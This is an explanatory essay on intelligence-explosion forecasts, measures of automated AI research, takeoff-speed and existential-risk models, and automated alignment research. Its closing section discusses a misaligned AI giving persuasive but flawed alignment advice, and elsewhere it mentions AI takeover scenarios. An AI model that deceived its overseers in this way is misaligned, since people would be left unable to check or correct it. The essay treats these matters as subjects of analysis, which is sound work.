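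These figures are compatible. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has run into this effect, because its staff now have trouble reviewing all the code Claude writes. The Decoder likewise describes human review as the new bottleneck. In this situation, the number of lines of code would keep rising even if research had stopped speeding up.

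Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The company put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. That increase shows rapid automation, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. If AI did a quarter of the work in no time at all and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. Each further increase in AI's share has a larger effect on speed, so a steady rise in the index could produce a sudden rise in pace as the share nears 100%.

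METR's October figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic is close to a doubling, but it isn't the same measurement as the company's in August. METR compared the pace of improvement with the pace in earlier years, whereas Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. Even a clear doubling wouldn't show whether an explosion is coming, because the pace may level off there or keep rising to ten times what it was. Telling which would take several more measurements, and much could happen between them if the pace was rising quickly.

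OpenAI's measures have the same limitation. They include staff productivity, the speed of experiments, and how often agents succeed or need human help on tasks of different lengths. The company's November estimate of how many research tasks its agents finish alone helps show how much research is automated, but not how much sooner the next model will be ready. That depends on whether those tasks were delaying the work.

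It is also unclear how anyone would respond to a worrying figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) notes that Chan and colleagues don't say how much automation would be too much. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not proposed any level at which their own measures would trigger limits. Without such a level, a company can report faster automation every quarter and decide each time that this is not yet a reason to slow down.

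## How past and present forecasts have done

Measurements can't yet settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, so anyone planning for one has to rely on forecasts. People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody had done so by December 2026. His wording allowed for being wrong, but missing by 26 years so far is a large error for a forecast that looked only 35 years ahead.

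Vinge's forecast window, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a promise of AI "within thirty years" can be renewed forever. He based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. Hardware kept improving, which is consistent with his forecast but doesn't confirm it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's feedback loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger, which is compatible with his forecast being right or wrong.

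### A database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined many more forecasts than Good's and Vinge's. Two researchers searched the literature for the paper and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving. This makes the predictions easy to compare but discards the forecasters' uncertainty. Under the same rule, Vinge's window becomes 2017, so his forecast counts as having already failed.

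The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But about a third of them put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Vinge's date of 2017 was 24 years away when he wrote. Cynics explain this by saying that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far away to be disproved during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

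By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. These forecasters had expected it in about as many years as other forecasters did, so later forecasters didn't seem to have learned much from the failures.

The most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions fell in the popular 16-to-25-year range, against 13 of 33 from non-experts, and that the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim and, leaving out dates after 2100, gave a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

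The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree with her. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how the forecaster reached the prediction, and it marked 62 entries as "expert authority". So an AI researcher who used a model would count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Good and Kurzweil each appear in both groups.

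Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual background. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
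| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Backgrounds did seem to matter, although some of these groups are very small. The table doesn't show which group was right. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because they know more about it, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes this second effect as a real bias towards early dates, as well as the tendency for optimistic predictions to be published more often. AI Impacts still guesses that AI predictions are fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

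The spreadsheet error doesn't affect the wide disagreement or the popularity of dates about twenty years away, because neither result used the misread column.

### Were any of the old forecasters good?

Armstrong and colleagues also studied some famous predictions in detail, including those for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated statements true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. Kurzweil scored himself much higher, at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, which is a good reason to have other people judge a forecaster's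 predictions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

Credentials were a poor guide to whose forecasts would prove accurate. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, included some of the best-qualified people alive. They expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to "improve themselves". Their plan was careful and probably the most credible forecast available at the time, but all these problems proved far harder than they thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's early successes would give way to disappointment. But he was too pessimistic when he suggested that computers might be close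 to the limit of what they could do.

It is hard to predict when human-level AI will arrive, partly because forecasters get no feedback. Experts generally do best at tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts that human-level AI will arrive in twenty years may never find out what was wrong with their reasoning.

### Benchmark scores

Forecasters who predict the best AI system's score on a particular test can find out within months how accurate they were. Recently their predictions have often been too low.

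The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In late 2025, it asked them what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

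This looks like an error of about five years, but there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while 14% would have been about two. A comment below the article points out that the earlier leading models had solved just one problem each but three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. A system with a one-in-three chance of solving each such problem would often solve anywhere from three to seven out of 15.

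The error fits a pattern, though. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. It happened again in the institute's survey of April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel predicted METR's stricter time horizon, at 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours was then less than one and a half doublings away, but the median expert didn't expect it until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028.

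Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good record of predicting benchmark scores therefore seems to be little help in choosing between someone who expects an intelligence explosion in five years and someone who expects none for decades.

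### When will AI match people?

In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Headlines about these dates can mislead because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

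The definition is also demanding. AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An intelligence explosion could begin much earlier, because AI would only have to master AI research. But if an explosion began in 2030, AGI would probably arrive soon afterwards. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore doubt either that AI will soon automate its own research or that this would speed up progress very much.

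The panel is forecasting what its members will agree on, which may differ from what AI can do. Questions like this are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, framed an earlier question of this type incorrectly, and the institute corrected it after readers found the error.

Researchers closer to the work often expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would get very good at coding, then take on larger parts of research, and finally run whole projects alone. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route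 to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

We can't tell from the interviews which side to believe. One researcher who used to work at a leading company said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Others told Field and colleagues that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics risk looking like cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. We also can't tell how common any of these views is, because the sample wasn't random and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

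One of the company researchers did give a forecast that others could check. He assumed that METR's ordinary time horizon, at 50% success, would keep doubling every four months, and guessed that it was about five doublings short of 40 hours. On that schedule, the horizon would be about five hours in May 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2027. METR had measured at least 16 hours by May 2026, so progress was well ahead of his forecast. But METR's current tasks can't measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so he may turn out to be right about the 40 hours without anyone being able to confirm it.

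The best-known recent forecast of automated research is the scenario AI 2027. As Field and colleagues summarise it, AI starts 2027 able to do research tasks under human direction and ends the year as a superintelligence, mainly because it has taken over AI research. The starting point is roughly right, because OpenAI's agents can finish many short research tasks but people still direct the work. The rest of the scenario can't be scored until 2027 is over. If superintelligence arrives later, that wouldn't necessarily contradict what the forecasters believed, since Epoch AI notes that one of them, Eli Lifland, at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031.

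Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has automated its research. Of the 20 interviewees who took a clear position, half expected AI companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, and a fifth expected the companies to release them publicly.

### How fast will a takeoff be?

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey. Eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period before then would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

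They measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a company trains a model with twice the computing power, and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

They then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that this evidence would settle most of the disagreement, though nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected AI to be that capable, or may have thought that this ability would not speed up progress much. When asked to assume instead that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study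 thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. There were only 18 participants, so a few different answers could have changed any of these medians.

The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. METR's October figure of 1.9 for Anthropic measures something different, but if effective compute grew steadily at 1.9 times its 2018–2024 pace, two years would bring 3.8 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The pace would have to keep rising for the threefold acceleration to happen in time.

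Even then, the result would be weak evidence of who forecasts better. An acceleration would favour the experts' forecast of 20% over the superforecasters' 8% by odds of 2.5 to 1, while its absence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1. Judging forecasters fairly requires many separate events, and a takeoff may happen only once.

Most predictions of takeoff speed are even harder to score because they are conditional. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, but only after a company has fully automated AI research. Their estimate can't be tested unless a company does so, and the result may then come too late to help anyone prepare.

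### What would it do to the world?

In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences of acceleration than about the acceleration itself. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%.

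Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and doubted that even AGI would overcome the physical obstacles and human resistance so quickly. People who agree on how fast AI will improve could therefore still make very different plans.

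There is almost no record for judging such forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, only 38 of the 172 questions have answers so far, and those concern short-term matters such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well on these questions overall. This result doesn't show which group to believe about catastrophes.

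The institute's panel has twice rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the most important of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these revisions made the forecasts more accurate.

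Researchers can sometimes test forecasts about AI's smaller effects by running an experiment instead of waiting for those effects to occur. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work in molecular biology, a skill that matters for biological weapons. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predict the results. Such a trial gives forecasters feedback they usually lack, but it can only test AI that already exists.

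## The view that superintelligent systems would solve the problems

Forecasters have mostly been bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but optimists about superintelligence don't need a date. They predict that if a system is far better than people at solving problems and has the right goal, people will get better results than they would alone. They don't have to say how the system would do it, just as someone who hires an excellent lawyer can expect a better chance of winning without knowing what the lawyer will argue.

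### From ability to results

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some possible action would solve a given problem, or at least make it smaller.
2. A superintelligent system is better than people at finding such actions.
3. The system aims to solve the problem in a way that people would accept.
4. It has the time and means to act, or people act on its advice.
5. So the problem is more likely to go away than if people worked on it alone.

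Step 3 is easy to forget. Yudkowsky mocked this mistake in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. A superintelligence could build a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future won't necessarily be full of giant cheesecakes, because the superintelligence may not want to build any. He thought people make the same mistake when they argue for AI because it could cure diseases, or against it because it could kill everyone. He still counted AI as a potential positive factor, since a system with the right goals could help against other global dangers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly claim that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously, while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value.

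The argument also requires superhuman minds to be partly predictable. Someone who holds the strong event-horizon view can't promise that superintelligent systems will cure cancer, because that is a prediction about the world after such minds arrive. They can say that a cure and ruin are both possible, but they have no grounds for calling either likely.

Vinge named human extinction as one possibility, but he also imagined a golden age with immortality, in which people who chose not to enhance themselves might seem to be "masters of godlike slaves". He presented this golden age as the most extravagant hope, not a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with his view that the old models would fail. Good declined to guess how later machines would work but said that human survival depended on them. This is also consistent, because he was predicting what the machines would achieve if they were docile.

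### Good's condition

Good had considered this condition years before his famous paper. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also expected the machines to cause new problems. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought that machines with the proper motivation could suggest political and economic remedies, and that they would need to do so to make up for the trouble their existence caused. He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, so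 that machines would not fight one another. If America and Russia each built one first, he presumed that the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Both of Good's examples are problems that arise when the machine works as intended. An obedient machine that cures diseases might cause overpopulation, but people could still trust its advice on how to respond. If the machine is misaligned, they can't trust its advice, including advice on how to control it. Good's 1965 requirement that the machine be docile excludes this case but does not solve it.

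Good later lost confidence that things would go well. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat found an unpublished biographical note that Good wrote in 1998. The opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper had said that survival depended on building such a machine early. In the note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He now doubted that people would stay in control of the machines, but not what the machines could do.

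### A century of medicine in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines. Small groups of very good researchers make most of these discoveries, so he thought that a huge number of AI researchers could speed them up at least tenfold. He didn't expect a thousandfold speed-up, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. He listed cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results.

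Amodei's essay describes what could happen if people manage the risks of AI, so his forecast is conditional as well. The advances he describes would also help with some problems much more than others. Faster biological research would help against a pandemic, including one that someone had started with the help of AI, but it would do nothing about a company or government that had used AI to seize power. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would naturally favour democracy and peace in the way he thought it would favour health.

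### Is it worth taking one large risk to end a smaller one?

Even optimists have to admit that creating superintelligence is risky. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared this risk with the risks of not having superintelligence. He distinguished a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, from a *step risk*, which people take once, during a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, because every year with nuclear weapons adds to the danger. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

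The first superintelligent system would bring a step risk, but if it were aligned, it might greatly reduce many state risks. Bostrom also argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If superintelligence came before another dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, it could help people handle that technology safely. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face the risk from superintelligence as well.

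Suppose that the state risk of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or something equally bad and permanent, is 0.2% a year. The chance of a catastrophe within n years is then

1 − 0.998^n

This comes to about 18% over a century and 9.5% over fifty years. If a superintelligent system would eliminate the state risk, getting it fifty years sooner could offset a step risk of roughly 9.5%.

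This calculation assumes the step would be perfectly safe in fifty years. In reality, some step risk would remain, so the case for waiting depends on how much safer the step becomes. If the risk is 20% now, waiting fifty years improves the overall chance of survival only if it brings the step risk below about 12%. If the risk is 5% now, even a perfectly safe step in fifty years would not justify the wait.

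The calculation also assumes that the state risk falls to zero afterwards. If superintelligence only halved it, an early arrival would make up for a step risk of only about 5%. The 0.2% is just an example. *Book review*, a post on LessWrong, uses the same figure for the yearly chance of nuclear war, which would not necessarily kill everyone. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe were 0.02%, the risk over fifty years would be only about 1%. Treaties and better vaccines might also lower the state risk without superintelligence.

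*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) calculates how long to wait before deploying AGI. At a state risk of 0.2% a year, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it makes a safe transition more than 0.2% more likely. If the step risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year, waiting remains worthwhile for about 22 years, by which time the step risk is just under 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks, in which case spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

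### Counting only the people alive now

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a working paper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die too. He considers only the interests of these existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy if

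(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would allow a risk of 33%. Bostrom's main models also let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest of them, the delay that maximises average life expectancy is

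t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If t is negative, launching immediately is best. The table gives the results for a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
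|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays therefore come in between.

Under the model, launching is the better choice even at risks that most people would find appalling, because ordinary deaths count as a harm of delay. At 2.5% a year, those deaths are more than twelve times as large as the state risk in the earlier example. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 22 years under Binder's rule but eight months under Bostrom's formula. The difference comes mostly from whose interests each calculation includes, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle whose interests should count.

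Someone who also cares about future generations would be much more patient. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a fifty-year delay would take up very little of that time, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 10,000 years on average. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003. He set this perspective aside in his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and when he posted it online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

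Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. His more detailed models therefore often favour moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that governments might carry out a pause badly. They might impose it too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or build a system of control that outlasts its purpose.

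### Can faster growth make the world safer?

The argument that people should hurry through a dangerous period applies to technology in general, and two economists have modelled it. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), the first version of this work, suggested that people may be living in a "time of perils", in which they have technologies that could destroy civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting themselves. As the economy grows, risk would rise at first and fall later.

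Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a *hazard rate*, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. In their simplest model it depends only on the level of technology, A, so they write it as δ(A). The chance that civilisation never has such a catastrophe is

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) dt

X is the cumulative risk over all future time. If technology always advances, it passes through each level once, and X can be written as a sum over levels instead of years:

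X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Each level of technology adds to X its hazard rate divided by the speed at which civilisation passes through it. Suppose one stretch of technology has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and takes fifty years to cross. It then adds 0.1 to X, and civilisation has about a 90% chance of getting through. At twice the speed, it adds 0.05 and the chance rises to about 95%. Speeding up helps even if the next levels are more dangerous, because in this model civilisation has to pass through them eventually.

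Faster progress lowers the total risk only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary speed-up can't change that, but a permanent one sometimes can, by making X finite. For example, if the hazard rate is 0.1/A and A grows as 1 + t, X is infinite, but if A grows as (1 + t)², X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. Halting progress makes catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small hazard is eventually fatal if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

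This result applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology can speed up but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate is A × (1 + t)^(−2), and A grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is ½, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k is 1½, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. An intelligence explosion may well resemble this example, since AI could improve its own software much faster than governments could write laws or agree on inspections.

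### Who pays for safety?

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to make the world safer. Consumption is C = A·x, where x is a number between 0 and 1 that the planner chooses, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α is greater than 0, and β is greater than both α and 1. If the planner does nothing, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. But because β is greater than α, society can become both richer and safer. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose technology becomes four times as advanced. If the planner lowers x from 1 to 0.4, consumption rises by 60%, while the hazard rate falls by 36%.

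The planner becomes more willing to do this as society gets richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a richer future is more worth protecting. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner cuts the hazard rate so fast that civilisation has a chance of lasting forever. This doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful today.

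The argument's weak point, at least for AI, is its assumption that a planner sets policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme policy failures could reverse their result. A company that races to build superintelligence gets much of the profit if things go well but bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies, so it has too little reason to pay for safety. Competing countries have the same problem, which worried Good in 1998. Greater wealth doesn't make rivals trust each other, even though it makes people more willing to pay for safety.

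The paper's main result also concerns state risks, but some of the danger from superintelligence is a step risk, and doing dangerous experiments sooner doesn't make them safer. If every experiment has a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk from them. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from a later version of the paper about experiments that become more dangerous when people do more of them at once. In that case, faster growth increases the risk from experiments while still reducing the state risk, so an intermediate speed can be best.

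Suppose that civilisation needs 100 experiments to reach safety and faces a state risk of 0.2% a year until then, and that experiments add a yearly risk of 0.01% times the square of the number done that year. Doing one a year takes a century and gives a cumulative risk of 0.21, almost all of it state risk. Doing 20 a year takes five years and also gives 0.21, almost all of it from the experiments. The best pace is between four and five a year, which gives about 0.09. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but an intelligence explosion would fit a great many experiments into a very short time and could easily exceed the best pace.

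### Are the perils temporary?

The idea of a time of perils, in which risk is high now but will later become very low, matters beyond this model. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.2% a year, civilisation could expect to last about 500 years, and removing all risk for the next century would add only 100 years. If the rate later fell to one in a million a year, civilisation could expect to last about a million years once it got through the dangerous century. People who think that present risks are high and that humanity could have a vast future must therefore assume that the risk will fall enormously. A tenfold fall wouldn't be enough, since civilisation would still have only about a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

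Thorstad objected in 2022 that people had mostly asserted this fall in risk without strong arguments. The objection has force because, on the usual account, technology has so far increased existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the objection and add that Thorstad also criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper. They believe the current version avoids his criticism.

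One answer from their paper is that if the risk never falls, humanity is doomed however fast it moves, so anyone hoping for a long future may as well plan for the case in which the risk does fall. But this answer takes into account only whether a catastrophe ever happens. Even if one is inevitable, it matters a great deal whether it comes in fifty years or five hundred, and rushing might bring it forward.

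Their other answer, the planner, does give a reason for the risk to fall. They compare the risk to environmental damage, which in some economic models first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. But a country that cleans up its own rivers gets most of the benefit, while one that gives up a dangerous AI project shares the benefit with the whole world and may fall behind its rivals.

Optimists can answer that superintelligence would itself end the perils. Bostrom suggests that an aligned system could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. This would be a much larger change than gradual growth in wealth, so it better explains how the risk could fall by a factor of a thousand or more. The fall in risk might not last, however. If several superintelligent systems served rival governments, each would add to the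 danger for as long as the rivalry continued, turning the step risk into a new state risk. Even a single well-behaved system would keep the world safe only while it and any successors kept the right goals.

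## Whether AI can be trusted to make AI safe

An aligned superintelligence might help people avoid wars and counter new weapons, but people would have to align it first. Alignment research is slow and difficult, and some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the work of finding and testing ways to align AI, which is called *automated alignment research*. If it works, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research, but people would then be relying on AI systems to assess whether AI systems are safe.

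### The circularity objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think this plan can't work. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", in the words that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had already given up on human researchers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem. One might expect someone so pessimistic about people to welcome help from machines, but the book rejects it. The argument goes roughly like this:

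1. Human researchers can't work out how to align a superintelligence, or can't do it in time. Otherwise they wouldn't need the AI.
2. An AI that is no better than they are can't work it out either. At best, it will honestly admit this.
3. So an AI that could solve the problem would have to be better than the best human researchers.
4. An AI that capable is dangerous unless someone has aligned it, and nobody knows how.
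5. So people can't trust the AI they need until they have solved the problem they need it for.

People could check an AI's solution instead of trusting the AI only if they understood most of what makes a solution correct. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one that looks just as good. A misaligned AI could give them a persuasive argument for a method that doesn't work. An AI with no hostile aims could do the same by accident if its training rewarded work that people approved of, because people also approve of convincing mistakes. People also can't safely test the method on a superintelligence, because the superintelligence could be dangerous if the method failed.

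The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 1 to step 2. If human researchers could solve the problem given more time, an AI only as good as they are could solve it sooner, because a company could run a hundred thousand copies at high speed. If the problem needs an idea that no human-level mind would have, the extra copies won't help. Nobody knows which is true, so the argument doesn't justify near-certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a similar position on the case for doom as a whole, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but not that it is more than 98% likely.

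### Proceeding in steps

OpenAI committed to using AI to make AI safe in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies of it, and use them to align much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, said that safety had lost out to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The team ended before it could build its automated researcher, so its end is better evidence of how firmly a company will keep such a promise than of whether the plan would work.

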